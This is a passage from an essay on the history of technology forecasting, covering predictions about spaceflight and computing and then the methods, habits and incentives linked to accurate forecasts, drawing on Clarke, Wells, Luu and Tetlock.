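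Tsiolkovsky's article had little effect at first. The Russian authorities seized the journal because of a different article in it, and few people elsewhere heard of his work. The American physicist Robert Goddard derived the equation independently in 1912, and Hermann Oberth, a physicist from Transylvania, did the same in about 1920.

Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth all said that fiction had drawn them to spaceflight. Tsiolkovsky wrote that Verne had probably planted the first seeds of the idea. Goddard was 17 when he imagined a craft that could fly to Mars, after reading newspaper serials based on Wells's *The War of the Worlds* and on a sequel by Garrett Serviss. In 1932 he wrote to Wells that the novel had "made a deep impression". Oberth recalled reading Verne's two Moon novels until he knew them by heart.

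Fiction interested these men in space travel, but the idea of using rockets came from physics. Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor* reports that Everett Bleiler's reference book of more than 3,000 early stories lists only about five before 1920 in which people use rockets to travel in space. Writers preferred antigravity. After Goddard published his work, rockets became the most popular vehicle, appearing in 169 magazine stories in the decade from 1926. Part of that increase reflects the number of stories the new magazines printed, but writers' preferences clearly changed.

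### What the rocket builders expected

Goddard's 1919 paper, published by the Smithsonian Institution, was mainly about reaching the upper atmosphere. It also included a calculation showing that an uncrewed rocket with several stages could hit the Moon, and newspapers seized on this in January 1920. An editorial writer at the *New York Times* wrote that Goddard "seems to lack the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools", claiming that a rocket could not work in a vacuum because it would have nothing to push against.

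A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, so it doesn't need air. Goddard had demonstrated this in 1916. In *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (Goddard, 1921), he reported that the thrust was greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than at full pressure. The *Times* printed a correction on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

In a famous editorial, a *New York Times* journalist wrongly mocked Robert Goddard, a working scientist, for claiming that rockets could work in space. The editorial, reprinted in part in Wright's *Trust the Science*, also accused Jules Verne of the same supposed error. In Verne's *Around the Moon*, published fifty years earlier, the travellers fire rockets in space to change their course, and Verne was right that this would work.

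In the 1921 article, Goddard suggested that a rocket could correct its course with sideways thrusts, guided by light-sensitive cells. Later probes steered in much this way, using light sensors to find their bearings from the Sun and stars and small rocket burns to adjust their paths.

He was much less willing to discuss dates. When a reporter asked how soon he expected to reach the Moon, he paced the floor and complained about newspapers. Robert Esnault-Pelterie, a French aircraft pioneer, did give an estimate in 1928. *By Rocket to the Moon*, a *Daily Mail* interview from Paris, reports that he was convinced people would be able to go to the Moon and back some day, but thought it might take many centuries of research. The first Moon landing came 41 years later. Like Wilbur Wright, who expected powered flight to take fifty years, he was much better at judging what was possible than when it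 would happen. He also rejected Verne's method, saying that nobody could make the journey in a projectile fired from a gun.

Oberth's 1923 book was more ambitious than Goddard's paper, since it proposed liquid fuel and human passengers. He also seems to have foreseen the military use of rockets. The rocket enthusiast Willy Ley recalled asking him in 1929 whether anyone would need rockets to carry mail over 500 kilometres. Oberth replied that people would need them to carry a thousand pounds of dynamite that far. The V-2, which first hit London in September 1944, carried about twice as much explosive over a somewhat shorter distance. As Carter notes, however, Ley told this story many years after the conversation, so later events may have influenced his memory of it.

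### Bickerton and Woolley

Alexander Bickerton, a chemist with his own theory of astronomy, attacked "this foolish idea of shooting at the moon" in 1926. Darling quotes his argument in *Bickerton, Alexander William (1842–1929)*. An object must travel at seven miles a second to escape the Earth, and at that speed each gram has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive Bickerton knew, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram, so it has only a tenth of the energy needed to escape, even with no load to carry. He concluded that the proposition "appears basically impossible".

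Like Newcomb on flight, Bickerton calculated correctly but for the wrong kind of machine. He assumed that the explosive had to escape too, but a rocket leaves its burnt fuel behind. If all the energy in nitroglycerine went into the exhaust, the exhaust would travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second, and the rocket equation gives a mass ratio of about 24. Each gram that escaped would need 23 grams of explosive, which contain about 34,500 calories, more than twice what the gram requires. Goddard had published an analysis of this problem seven years earlier.

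Bickerton, who was 84 when he dismissed the Moon rocket, was an atypical representative of established science. He had been the first professor of chemistry at Canterbury College in New Zealand, where, according to Christchurch City Libraries' *Professor A W Bickerton*, Ernest Rutherford was his most famous pupil. He lost his post at 60 because he would not give up his theory about colliding stars. In *A Belated Apology*, a newspaper interview, he said he could not make a living from lectures because people had heard he was "a faddist".

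More conventional scientists also had doubts about spaceflight. The astronomer William Pickering told a magazine in 1927 that the only feasible way to get to the Moon was to look at it through a good telescope. In 1938, after Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion frightened some listeners, the news agency Science Service tried to reassure them by arguing that a rocket could not carry enough fuel to escape even from Mars, where gravity is weaker. Escaping from Mars takes a speed of about 5 kilometres a second, so a rocket with the V-2's exhaust speed would need a mass ratio of about 12, the same as a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen would need to leave the Earth.

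The best-known sceptic was Richard Woolley. When he arrived in London in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, then the most prestigious post in British astronomy, he told reporters that talk of space travel was "utter bilge". Sputnik went into orbit 21 months later. A columnist writing as Pharos (1956) in *The Spectator* thought Woolley deserved a medal for the remark. In May 1957 another contributor to the magazine compared him with Newcomb in *Going Up* (1957).

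Woolley's full remarks were more reasonable than the two words people remember. In *Reaching for the Stars*, Watson quotes him as doubting that anybody would ever pay for space travel, and as saying that the same money would teach us more if spent on telescopes. The astronomer Mike Dworetsky, in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, adds that Woolley predicted going to the Moon would "cost as much as a major war". Apollo cost about $25 billion, not far below the usual estimate of $30 billion for American spending on the Korean War. Dworetsky also says Woolley knew about the plans to launch small satellites, and failed only to foresee that a government would spend so much for prestige.

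McCrea, in *Richard van der Riet Woolley 1906-1986*, offers the further excuse that Woolley had just stepped off a delayed 36-hour flight when he made his 1956 forecast. But tiredness doesn't explain his 1936 review of a book on rockets for *Nature*, in which he said that the difficulties were so fundamental that "we are forced to dismiss the notion as essentially impracticable". He was unmoved by the book's reminder of how wrong people had been about aeroplanes. He was wrong in 1936 about what engineers could do, whereas his 1956 forecast was good on cost and bad on politics.

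Some science fiction editors were sceptical too. T. O'Conor Sloane, who edited *Amazing Stories* in the early 1930s, published many stories about space travel but told readers that the acceleration would crush the pilot. This was a sensible worry, which Carter says was settled only by test flights and centrifuge experiments in the late 1950s. Hugo Gernsback, the magazine's founder, disagreed with Sloane and compared the scientists who scoffed at spaceflight with those who had scoffed at aeroplanes.

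### What the stories got right and wrong

The most accurate space stories of this period borrowed heavily from the rocket builders, and some were written by builders themselves. A 1934 magazine article profiled the world's leading "Men of Space", five of whom were rocket society officers who also wrote science fiction. Otto Willi Gail's novel *The Shot into Infinity*, translated from German in 1929, features a three-stage rocket whose first stage burns out after 98 seconds; Apollo 11's burned for nearly three minutes. Gail credited Oberth and Goddard for the science in his preface.

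Authors who did not follow the research could be very wrong. In Harl Vincent's "The Explorers of Callisto" (1930), three friends fly to the Moon in a converted aeroplane forty feet long, with a propeller for the lower atmosphere. Its inventor shows it to the other two and suggests leaving in two days.

Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 article on satellites belongs with the engineers' work, because his first professionally published stories did not appear until 1946. He was right about the orbit but wrong to expect crewed stations. Like other writers in their stories, Clarke did not foresee the transistor in his non-fiction. It was invented in 1947, replaced vacuum tubes, and helped make small automatic satellites practical.

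Most authors also failed to foresee that governments would pay for the rockets that took people into space and to the Moon. Verne's gun club raises its money by public subscription, and companies build most of Robert Heinlein's early Moon rockets. In his *Rocket Ship Galileo* (1947), teenage boys do much of the work. The SF Encyclopedia names William Tenn's "Alexander the Bait" (1946) as the only American story to go against this trend by giving the job to huge government institutions. But Carter describes an earlier partial exception, a 1929 story in which the Smithsonian builds a Moon rocket with a government grant.

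Many stories about the first landing also left out the television audience. The encyclopedia lists three that included it, by Homer Eon Flint in 1918, Clarke in 1951 and Raymond F. Jones in 1953. Television was no longer exotic by the early 1950s. German engineers had watched a V-2 launch on a television monitor in October 1942.

Hardly anyone expected people to reach the Moon and then stop going. The last astronauts left it in December 1972, and Carter, writing soon afterwards, thought this was the biggest surprise of all. Isaac Asimov's story "Trends" (1939) did not predict the halt either, although in it Congress bans research on space travel in 1973. A religious revival causes that ban, and it comes before anyone has reached the Moon. The real programme ended because it was expensive and the public and politicians had lost interest.

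It is unclear whether these stories brought spaceflight closer. The SF Encyclopedia suggests that the American government could not have spent so much on space exploration if science fiction had not encouraged the public to want it. Carter raises the opposite possibility, that people were slower to take rocket engineers seriously because they associated spaceflight with fantasy. The timing better supports a political explanation. President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit.

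### Robots, giant machines and three exceptions

Woolley was slow to accept computers as well. McCrea says Woolley did his own calculations on a hand-cranked machine until two colleagues used the observatory's computer to solve, in one afternoon, an equation that he could not. He then became an enthusiast. Most novelists were no quicker, and those who wrote about computers tended to make them enormous. The computer in Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) is miles long. The starship in Heinlein's *Starman Jones* (1953) has a computer, but its crew look up numbers in printed tables and convert them by hand before entering them.

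Science fiction writers who expected more powerful computers to be larger were extrapolating reasonably from the machines of the time. The ENIAC, an American computer completed in late 1945, weighed about 30 tons and had some 18,000 valves. The main exceptions to this expectation are stories about communication, whose writers cared more about what people would do with a machine than how it would calculate.

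E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is the earliest of the three best-known examples. People live underground in separate rooms, where buttons supply music, literature, food and baths. They give lectures to distant audiences and see each other on glowing plates, though Forster wrote that the image "did not transmit nuances of expression". The main character knows several thousand people but dislikes meeting them. When she switches her room's connections back on after three minutes alone, she receives a burst of calls and questions.

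Readers now often treat Forster's story as a prediction of the internet, and its description of remote friendship is impressive. The devices were less original, because Albert Robida and others had already described moving pictures and conversations sent by wire. Forster's machine never calculates anything or searches for information, and the only book in the room is its instruction manual. He meant the story as a warning and later called it a reaction to one of Wells's early visions of heaven. Its two main social predictions are wrong, because people still travel and meet, and no single machine controls everything they need.

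Murray Leinster came much closer in "A Logic Named Joe", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1946. In the story, most homes have a "logic", which looks like a television set with keys. Logics connect to "tanks", buildings full of stored facts and recorded programmes, and the tanks connect to each other. People use logics to make video calls, watch programmes, check the weather and share prices, and look up historical trivia. Businesses use them to keep accounts.

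Leinster also foresaw some of the problems. A faulty logic removes the filters from the whole system, so anyone can get instructions for murder or robbery, and a woman uses the network to track down an old boyfriend. The engineers cannot turn the system off because everybody depends on it. Leinster was wrong about the hardware, which uses relays, and about one company looking after it all. But the ENIAC had become public knowledge only a few weeks before the story came out, so this prediction might deserve a 5 on Arb's scale of difficulty.

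Frederik Pohl described a portable device much like a smartphone in *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, serialized in 1965 and 1966. His "joymaker" lets its owner make calls, pay for things, look up facts and get a drink. It does little computing itself and communicates by radio with a central computer, much as phones now rely on distant data centres.

Pohl set the story more than five hundred years in the future, but in a note to the 1969 book edition he suggested that such devices might be less than fifty years away. He was right, since the iPhone went on sale in 2007. His prediction was easier than Leinster's because by 1965 researchers at several universities were already sharing large computers through remote terminals. Pohl only had to imagine the terminal becoming portable and the service reaching everyone.

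### Bush, Licklider and Moore

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed American military research during the Second World War, published "As We May Think" in *The Atlantic Monthly* in July 1945, eight months before Leinster's story. He proposed the "memex", a desk that would store a person's books, letters and records on microfilm and display them on screens. Its owner could link any two items, so that one would call up the other, and copy a trail of links for a friend. Web links work on a similar principle.

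Bush had built some of the most advanced calculating machines of the 1930s and knew far more about computing than Leinster, but Leinster's device was closer to what people eventually used. The memex was not connected to other desks, and it stored photographs of pages rather than digital data. Bush also predicted that future calculating machines would be electrical and run at 100 times present speeds "or more". The ENIAC, which the army was already building, was about a thousand times as fast as earlier electromechanical machines.

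But Bush gave a better reason for expecting change. He wrote that the world had reached "an age of cheap complex devices of great reliability" and that something was bound to come of it. His article also influenced the people who built such systems. Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, read it in 1945 and told Bush in 1962 that it had affected his work.

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who turned to computing, made the most accurate forecasts of networks. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), he imagined that in 10 or 15 years computer centres would take on the functions of libraries and be connected to one another by fast lines and to users by leased wires. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, linked its first computers in 1969 and had dozens of sites by 1975. His timing was good for researchers, but most of the public didn't get access to networks until the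 1990s.

Licklider's 1960 forecast was partly a plan, and he did much to make it come true. From 1962 he ran the computing office of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where he funded work on shared computers and urged his grantees to think about connecting them. His successors at the office built the ARPANET.

His social predictions were less reliable. In "The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968), he and Robert Taylor correctly expected people to form online communities based on "common interest" instead of location. They also asked whether access would be a privilege or a right, and worried that it might widen differences between people. But they thought that if everyone could get online, improving the network's software would create enough work to end unemployment forever.

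In "Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits", published in *Electronics* in April 1965, Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. The number was then about 60, and he expected ten more doublings, to about 65,000 by 1975. The densest chips of that year came within about a factor of two of his prediction. Moore then changed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

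Moore predicted that the trend would bring ordinary people "home computers", automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. A cartoon with the article showed a salesman offering small home computers in a department store. Pohl's joymaker first appeared the same year. But Moore added that homes might have only terminals connected to a central computer. His forecast may have helped to fulfil itself, because chip companies later used the rate of progress he predicted as a target.

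Bush, Licklider and Moore are famous partly because they were right, and other experts badly underestimated the demand for computers. Vivian Bowden, whose job was to sell computers for the British firm Ferranti, recalled asking the physicist Douglas Hartree for advice in about 1951. Hartree, who had built calculating machines, told him that the three computers then under construction in Britain could do all the calculations the country would ever need. If Bowden's recollection is accurate, Hartree made much the same mistake as Chanute did about passenger aircraft. He understood the machine but underestimated how many uses people would find for it once it was cheap.

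### Four technologies compared

The table combines these two histories with those of flight and atomic energy. Each row is based on only a few people, and a dash means they made no clear prediction of that kind. Builders include scientists who worked out the theory of a technology and people who made the devices.

| Technology | Group | Feasibility | Timing | Form | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
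| Flight | Builders: Chanute, Wilbur Wright | Right | Mixed | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
| Flight | Outside experts: Le Conte, Newcomb | Wrong about aeroplanes | – | Partly right about airships | Wrong |
| Flight | Essayist: Wells | Right | Right but very cautious | Mostly wrong | Right about war, wrong about transport |
| Atomic energy | Scientists: Soddy, Rutherford, Szilard | Soddy and Szilard right, Rutherford wrong | – | Szilard right about the chain reaction | Mixed |
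| Atomic energy | Fiction: Wells, Cartmill | Right | Wells close, mostly by luck | Mostly wrong | Mixed |
| Spaceflight | Builders: Tsiolkovsky, Goddard, Oberth, Esnault-Pelterie, Clarke | Right | Few dates, mostly too late | Right about rockets, wrong about crewed relay stations | Mostly right about missiles and satellites |
| Spaceflight | Outside experts: Bickerton, Woolley | Wrong | – | – | Woolley right about cost, wrong about funding |
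| Spaceflight | Fiction: Verne, Gail, Vincent, Heinlein | Right | Few dates meant seriously | Mostly wrong before 1920, mixed later | Mostly wrong about funding |
| Computing | Builders: Bush, Licklider, Moore, Hartree | Right | Licklider and Moore mostly right | Mixed | Mixed |
| Computing | Fiction: Forster, Leinster, Pohl | Right | Pohl right in his note | Leinster and Pohl mostly right | Mixed, with striking hits |

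Builders have the best record on feasibility, with Rutherford as the main exception, and outside experts have the worst. The fiction writers were right about feasibility in every row, but this result is much weaker than it seems, because a writer who thinks a machine is impossible will rarely write a story about it, and one who does can suppose that it works. For decades antigravity was more popular in fiction than rockets, though nobody has built an antigravity machine.

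Choosing these four technologies also favours people who predicted success, because all four succeeded. Woolley's doubts would look better in a table that included failed predictions, such as colonies on Mars.

The choice of subjects also helps the novelists because these subjects interested them. A table that included antibiotics and the transistor would have far more blanks in the fiction rows. For computing, later readers picked out most of the people in both groups' rows because they had been right. Leinster's story was one of thousands in the magazines of the 1930s and 1940s, and a reader in 1946 would have had no obvious way to know which one to believe.

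## Methods, incentives and habits that went with accuracy

A reader in 1946 could have picked out Leinster's story from the magazines as an accurate forecast only by knowing what kind of forecast tends to come true. Most people who have tried to explain accuracy relied on a few famous cases whose outcomes they already knew. The best tests are Philip Tetlock's, which mostly concern politics and economics.

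### Failures of nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke gave the best-known explanation of past sceptics' mistakes, which he divided into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept where they lead. In a failure of imagination, he reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) reproduces long passages from the 1999 edition of Clarke's book.

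Clarke's main example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, scientists were identifying the elements in the Sun from its light.

Clarke considered the dismissal of the long-range missile the greatest failure of nerve in history. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush told a Senate committee that a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a city would not exist for a very long time. The bomb weighed about five tons, so Clarke estimated that the rocket would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the V-2. He says the Americans then neglected long-range rockets for almost five years, while the Soviet Union built the large rocket. The Soviet rocket flew its full range in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October.

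"Nerve" poorly describes some of Clarke's other cases. He thought Newcomb and the critics of spaceflight lacked the courage to believe their own mathematics. But Newcomb's error about speed and Bickerton's about fuel were mistakes in physics, which courage would not have corrected.

The two failures are also hard to tell apart without hindsight. Clarke counted Rutherford's "moonshine" speech as a failure of imagination because nobody had yet discovered fission. But Szilard thought of the chain reaction soon after reading about the speech, using facts that Rutherford also knew, so one could equally call the speech a failure of nerve.

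In a talk in about 1970, Clarke used the phrase "failure of imagination" for a different mistake, in which people accept that an invention works but misjudge what others will do with it. He gave the examples of the chief engineer of the British Post Office, who supposedly said that Britain did not need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys, and of people who expected little from cars because there were no roads outside the cities. Chanute made the same mistake about passenger aircraft, and Hartree made it about computers. Among builders, it was more common than either of the failures in Clarke's book.

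Clarke's remedy was to follow every technical trend to its logical conclusion. A forecaster who does this is less likely to miss real inventions but will expect many that never arrive. In the same talk, Clarke predicted that within ten years homes would have a console with a screen, camera and keyboard, on which people could read any newspaper in the world. He was right about the device but at least fifteen years too early. He also expected families to buy a month's dehydrated meals in one package, and thought specially bred apes could be doing the housework by 2001.

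The book contains an unintended test of imagination as a method of prediction. Clarke listed 16 things people had expected for centuries and 16 discoveries that, as far as he knew, nobody had foreseen much in advance. People have clearly achieved seven of the expected ones: cars, flying machines, steam engines, submarines, spaceships, telephones and the transmutation of elements. The other nine include immortality, teleportation and conversation with the dead. The list of surprises is also unreliable, because newspapers were describing television by 1877, and Soddy and Wells discussed nuclear energy decades before the first reactor.

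Clarke claimed that almost all reliable prophets would be readers or writers of science fiction, but that at most 1% of its readers would be reliable prophets. He gave no evidence for either claim. Even if both were right, we would have very little reason to believe someone's predictions just because they read science fiction.

### The maxim about elderly scientists

Clarke also wrote the famous maxim that an eminent, elderly scientist is nearly always right to call something possible and usually wrong to call it impossible. The SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* notes that the maxim appeared in the original 1962 book, where Clarke jokingly defined "elderly" as over 30 in physics, mathematics and astronautics. The table gives the ages at which some scientists and engineers made well-known claims.

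| Person | Age | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bickerton, 1926 | 84 | A rocket to the Moon is basically impossible | Wrong |
| Newcomb, 1903 | 68 | Flight needs a new metal or a new force | Wrong |
| Le Conte, 1888 | 65 | A true flying machine is impossible | Wrong |
| Chanute, 1894 | 62 | Flight is possible | Right |
| Rutherford, 1933 | 62 | Power from transforming atoms is "moonshine" | Wrong |
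| Fleischmann, 1989 | 61 | Nuclear fusion works at room temperature | Wrong, as far as anyone has shown |
| Bush, 1945 | 55 | An intercontinental missile is a very long way off | Wrong |
| Woolley, 1936 | 29 | Spaceflight is essentially impracticable | Wrong |

Age doesn't separate the good judges from the bad ones. Chanute was as old as Rutherford, and Woolley wasn't elderly even by Clarke's definition. The main difference between Chanute and Newcomb was that Chanute had studied the experiments closely, and he conducted his own soon afterwards.

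The maxim's claim that eminent scientists are "very probably" wrong when they call something impossible also depends on a selection effect, since people remember these sceptics because they were wrong. The scientists who ridiculed the attempt to make rain in Texas with dynamite were right, as are those who reject perpetual-motion machines. Nobody has counted how often such judgements are wrong, so "very probably" is not based on data.

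Martin Fleischmann, a distinguished British chemist, is a counterexample to the other half of the maxim. He and Stanley Pons announced in 1989 that they had produced fusion in a laboratory flask, but other laboratories could not reliably repeat the result. 4gravitons' *When You Shouldn't Listen to a Distinguished but Elderly Scientist* (2018) discusses a similar case in mathematics. Michael Atiyah, then 89, claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that other mathematicians did not accept. This half of the maxim is usually very hard to refute, though, because someone who says something is possible without giving a date can always say it will happen later.

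Isaac Asimov, thinking of pseudoscience, proposed an exception in 1977. He wrote that if the public rallies with great emotion around an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right after all. The exception is sensible, but it means that a forecaster has to consider the idea as well as the age of its critics.

### Wells and the hour's journey

In *Anticipations*, H. G. Wells started with one mechanical change, faster transport, and worked out its consequences in order. He chose transport because he thought it would develop in much the same way whatever happened in politics. He contrasted his method with what he called a "rule-of-three sum". If London had grown sevenfold in a century, a lazy forecaster would multiply by seven again and imagine a gigantic, crowded city. Wells admitted he had made this mistake himself.

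His best derivation concerned the size of cities. He assumed that people would travel at most an hour each way to work, so the distance they could cover in that time limited a city's radius. This was about four miles on foot and up to eight with horses. A cheap train at 30 miles an hour would extend the radius to 30 miles. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the available land would increase from about 50 square miles for walkers to more than 2,800.

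Wells then asked who would use the extra land. He thought gardens, privacy and healthier children would draw families outward, while shops, schools and theatres would hold them near the centre. He expected telephones, parcel deliveries and new local schools to weaken most of these ties to the centre. He concluded that great cities would spread into suburbs, while their centres would remain places for shopping and entertainment. Cities changed much as he forecast. The population of inner London fell by roughly half between 1911 and 1981, and by 2000 about half of all Americans lived in suburbs.

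The same method gave him a good description of the motorway. He reasoned that buses delayed by horse traffic would need their own roads, which would be wide and smooth, with separate lanes for each direction and bridges where routes crossed. But he expected private companies to build them, perhaps within the decade, and imagined English readers learning in 1910 that America and Germany already had thousands of miles. Governments built most of them, and Britain's first motorway opened in 1958.

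The method failed when Wells predicted these cities' populations. He reasoned that a city's population depends on the area whose trade it controls, and that better transport would enlarge this area. He thought it "fairly safe" that London, St Petersburg and Berlin would each pass 20 million, and that New York, Philadelphia and Chicago would probably reach 40 million. He imagined very spread-out cities, so the fairest count includes everyone living within 100 miles. By that measure, London had passed 20 million by 2000, but Berlin had not, and Chicago had less than half the number he predicted.

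Wells derived his forecast for the suburbs from a speed and a limit on how long people would travel, but he gave figures for the populations after admitting that he could find no data on the upper limit. The method also depends on starting with the right machine. Wells left aviation out of the chapter on transport because he did not expect it to matter much, so nothing that followed could take account of it.

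Wells defended the idea behind his method in a 1902 lecture, published in New York as *The Discovery of the Future* (1913). Geologists had reconstructed a past that nobody had seen by asking what caused the rocks and fossils in front of them, and he thought people could reason forward from causes in the same way. He expected this to work for society as a whole but not for individual lives, just as anyone can predict the shape of a heap of sand tipped from a cart without knowing where each grain will land.

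Wells acknowledged that a Napoleon influences other people in a way that a large grain of sand does not influence other grains. He replied that exceptional people may speed up or delay events but rarely change where they lead, though he offered no test of this. If he was right, his method should be better at predicting outcomes than dates, which fits his record on motorways. It would not have helped anyone predict that Americans would land on the Moon in 1969 and stop going three years later, since both events depended on decisions by a few politicians.

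Wells also tried to explain when inventions appear. He asked why nobody built a steam locomotive in Roman times, when people already knew something of what steam could do, and answered that a complicated machine needs a simpler, profitable predecessor. Owners of flooded English coal mines would pay even for a crude steam pump, and a century of improvements produced an engine good enough to put on wheels. This suggests looking for the first customer who would pay for a poor version of an invention. Nobody has tested whether forecasters who do this predict dates more accurately.

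### Luu on knowledge and big ideas

Dan Luu studied a similar question by comparing forecasters who wrote much more recently. Luu found that the futurists on Wikipedia's list had poor records, then looked for people with better ones to see what they did differently.

In 2004, Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, made nine scorable predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu gave him credit for four and a half. Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote internal memos in the 1990s that became public in a court case. Their predictions had no dates, so Luu could not calculate a hit rate, but thought their general picture was uncannily accurate. For example, the executives foresaw that the web browser could become a platform more important than any operating system.

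Luu concluded that accurate forecasters knew their subjects in detail and examined their own mistakes. Yegge thought Luu and other readers had marked him too generously. The Microsoft executives criticised themselves for not foreseeing that incompatibility with older software would ruin some of their products.

The futurists tended to apply one big idea to everything. Michio Kaku expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 but fibre optics to survive, because he thought fibre optics relied on quantum effects and microprocessors did not. Ray Kurzweil applied accelerating growth to life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within a decade the increase would exceed a year annually. Luu points out that the actual rate was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. As the predicted date approached, Kurzweil postponed it instead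 of changing his method.

Pessimists behaved the same way. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they did not, he changed the period in the text to "the 1970s and 1980s".

Luu's sample cannot show that these habits cause accuracy. Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory because they seemed to have been right, and admits that this could introduce several biases. Luu doubts that Yegge was just lucky, since Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. But Yegge was predicting his own industry a few years ahead, while many of the futurists were predicting everything over several decades. Microsoft could also help bring about the future that its executives described.

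Some of Luu's own cases don't fit the conclusion. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, the best score in the comparison. He did it mainly by betting against people who had made rash claims. That requires judgment about which bets to accept more than deep knowledge of each subject. Betting this way rarely reveals a major change before it is obvious. Steve Ballmer, who succeeded Gates at Microsoft, knew the industry as well as anyone and still said the iPhone had "no chance" of winning a significant share of the market. In a much larger sample, Wise found no link between expertise in a technology and accuracy. Detailed knowledge probably helps most over short periods, when the forecaster already knows what other people are building.

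### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) avoids the worst of these problems because he chose the questions and collected the answers before anyone knew the outcomes. From the 1980s he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to estimate probabilities, and he collected about 82,000 estimates. A typical question asked whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. The possible answers covered every outcome, so Tetlock could compare the experts with random guessing.

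On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing. Specialists did no better in their own field than experts in other fields, much as Wise had found for technology. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat both groups. The best experts' forecasts accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while formal statistical models accounted for 47%.

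The experts' way of thinking affected their accuracy more than their knowledge did. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small things. Foxes drew on several theories, doubted all of them and made better forecasts. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialties, apparently because they used their knowledge to defend a favourite theory. Luu's finding about big ideas closely matches Tetlock's. The agreement is more impressive because Luu says he wrote almost all of the comparison before reading Tetlock's account.

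Tetlock then led the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions on world events. The project randomly assigned many of the volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams, so it could show whether training or teamwork caused any improvement in accuracy.

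In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that about an hour of training in using base rates and avoiding common errors of judgment improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a whole year. Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. The project also put the top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, in teams together, and their accuracy then improved by about 50%. They weren't assigned to these teams at random, so teamwork may not explain all of that improvement.

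Superforecasters changed their estimates often and usually by small amounts. A commitment to updating and self-improvement predicted accuracy about three times as well as intelligence did. Luu's notes on the book put the typical superforecaster at about the 80th percentile for intelligence and other participants at about the 70th.

### From elections to inventions

Most of these results come from short-range questions. The longer forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 book mainly covered three to five years, and most of those in the Good Judgment Project covered only a few months. Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy describes an unpublished report on the project, which found that about 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at saying which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters were well above chance, and roughly as accurate as they were at 125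 days. This suggests that their skill might fade slowly, but a year of data can't show how accurate they would be over thirty years.

Predicting inventions also requires thinking of them, a skill that tournaments do not measure because the organisers write the questions and list the possible answers. Leinster thought of a home terminal connected to a vast store of information, whereas tournament organisers would have given every participant that idea in the question. Base rates are also much harder to find for new machines than for elections. Superforecasters gain by updating as news arrives, but an author who publishes a book about the next century is stuck with its predictions.

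Luu makes a reasonable counterargument that technology forecasts may remain useful for longer than political ones when they concern a steady trend. Many political events depend on coincidences, such as those that set off the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. It was arguably easier in 1980 to guess that computers would keep getting smaller and faster.

The closest evidence comes from a 2023 paper by Tetlock and colleagues on forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. The experts predicted whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether their borders would move, both of which seldom happen. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time.

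This result is the best reason to think that knowledge of a technology can help over decades. A nuclear programme takes years and needs materials and equipment that specialists know how to look for, while a border can change after a sudden political collapse. But the specialists were predicting who would acquire an existing weapon. Rutherford's knowledge did not help him judge whether anyone could invent a new source of energy.

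### What forecasters stood to gain

People often explain these errors by incentives. These explanations are plausible, but nearly all the evidence for them is anecdotal. Scientists are said to have been too cautious because endorsing a fringe idea could ruin their reputations, and novelists too bold because vivid ideas sell. Inventors had products to promote.

There is some evidence that scientists took a risk by supporting flight and rockets. Chanute said that engineers had avoided the subject of flight because of its bad reputation, and newspapers ridiculed Goddard. Clarke reports that scientists derided early proposals for space travel. That risk could explain why many stayed silent, but it does not explain the loudest sceptics well. Newcomb was famous and had retired from his government post, so he had little to lose by being open-minded. Bickerton had already sacrificed his career to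 an unpopular theory, but he still attacked the idea of a Moon rocket.

The best evidence about novelists is what they said about themselves. Wells wrote in *Anticipations* that earlier forecasters had usually chosen fiction and found the opportunity for satire "too much for the writer", which is one reason he gave up stories for that book. But he also tended to set events late for the sake of sceptical readers, which suggests that wanting to please an audience could also make a novelist too cautious. Clarke thought that his non-fiction would have failed if it seemed "completely reasonable". Nobody has tested whether the same writers were more accurate when they were paid for accuracy rather than entertainment.

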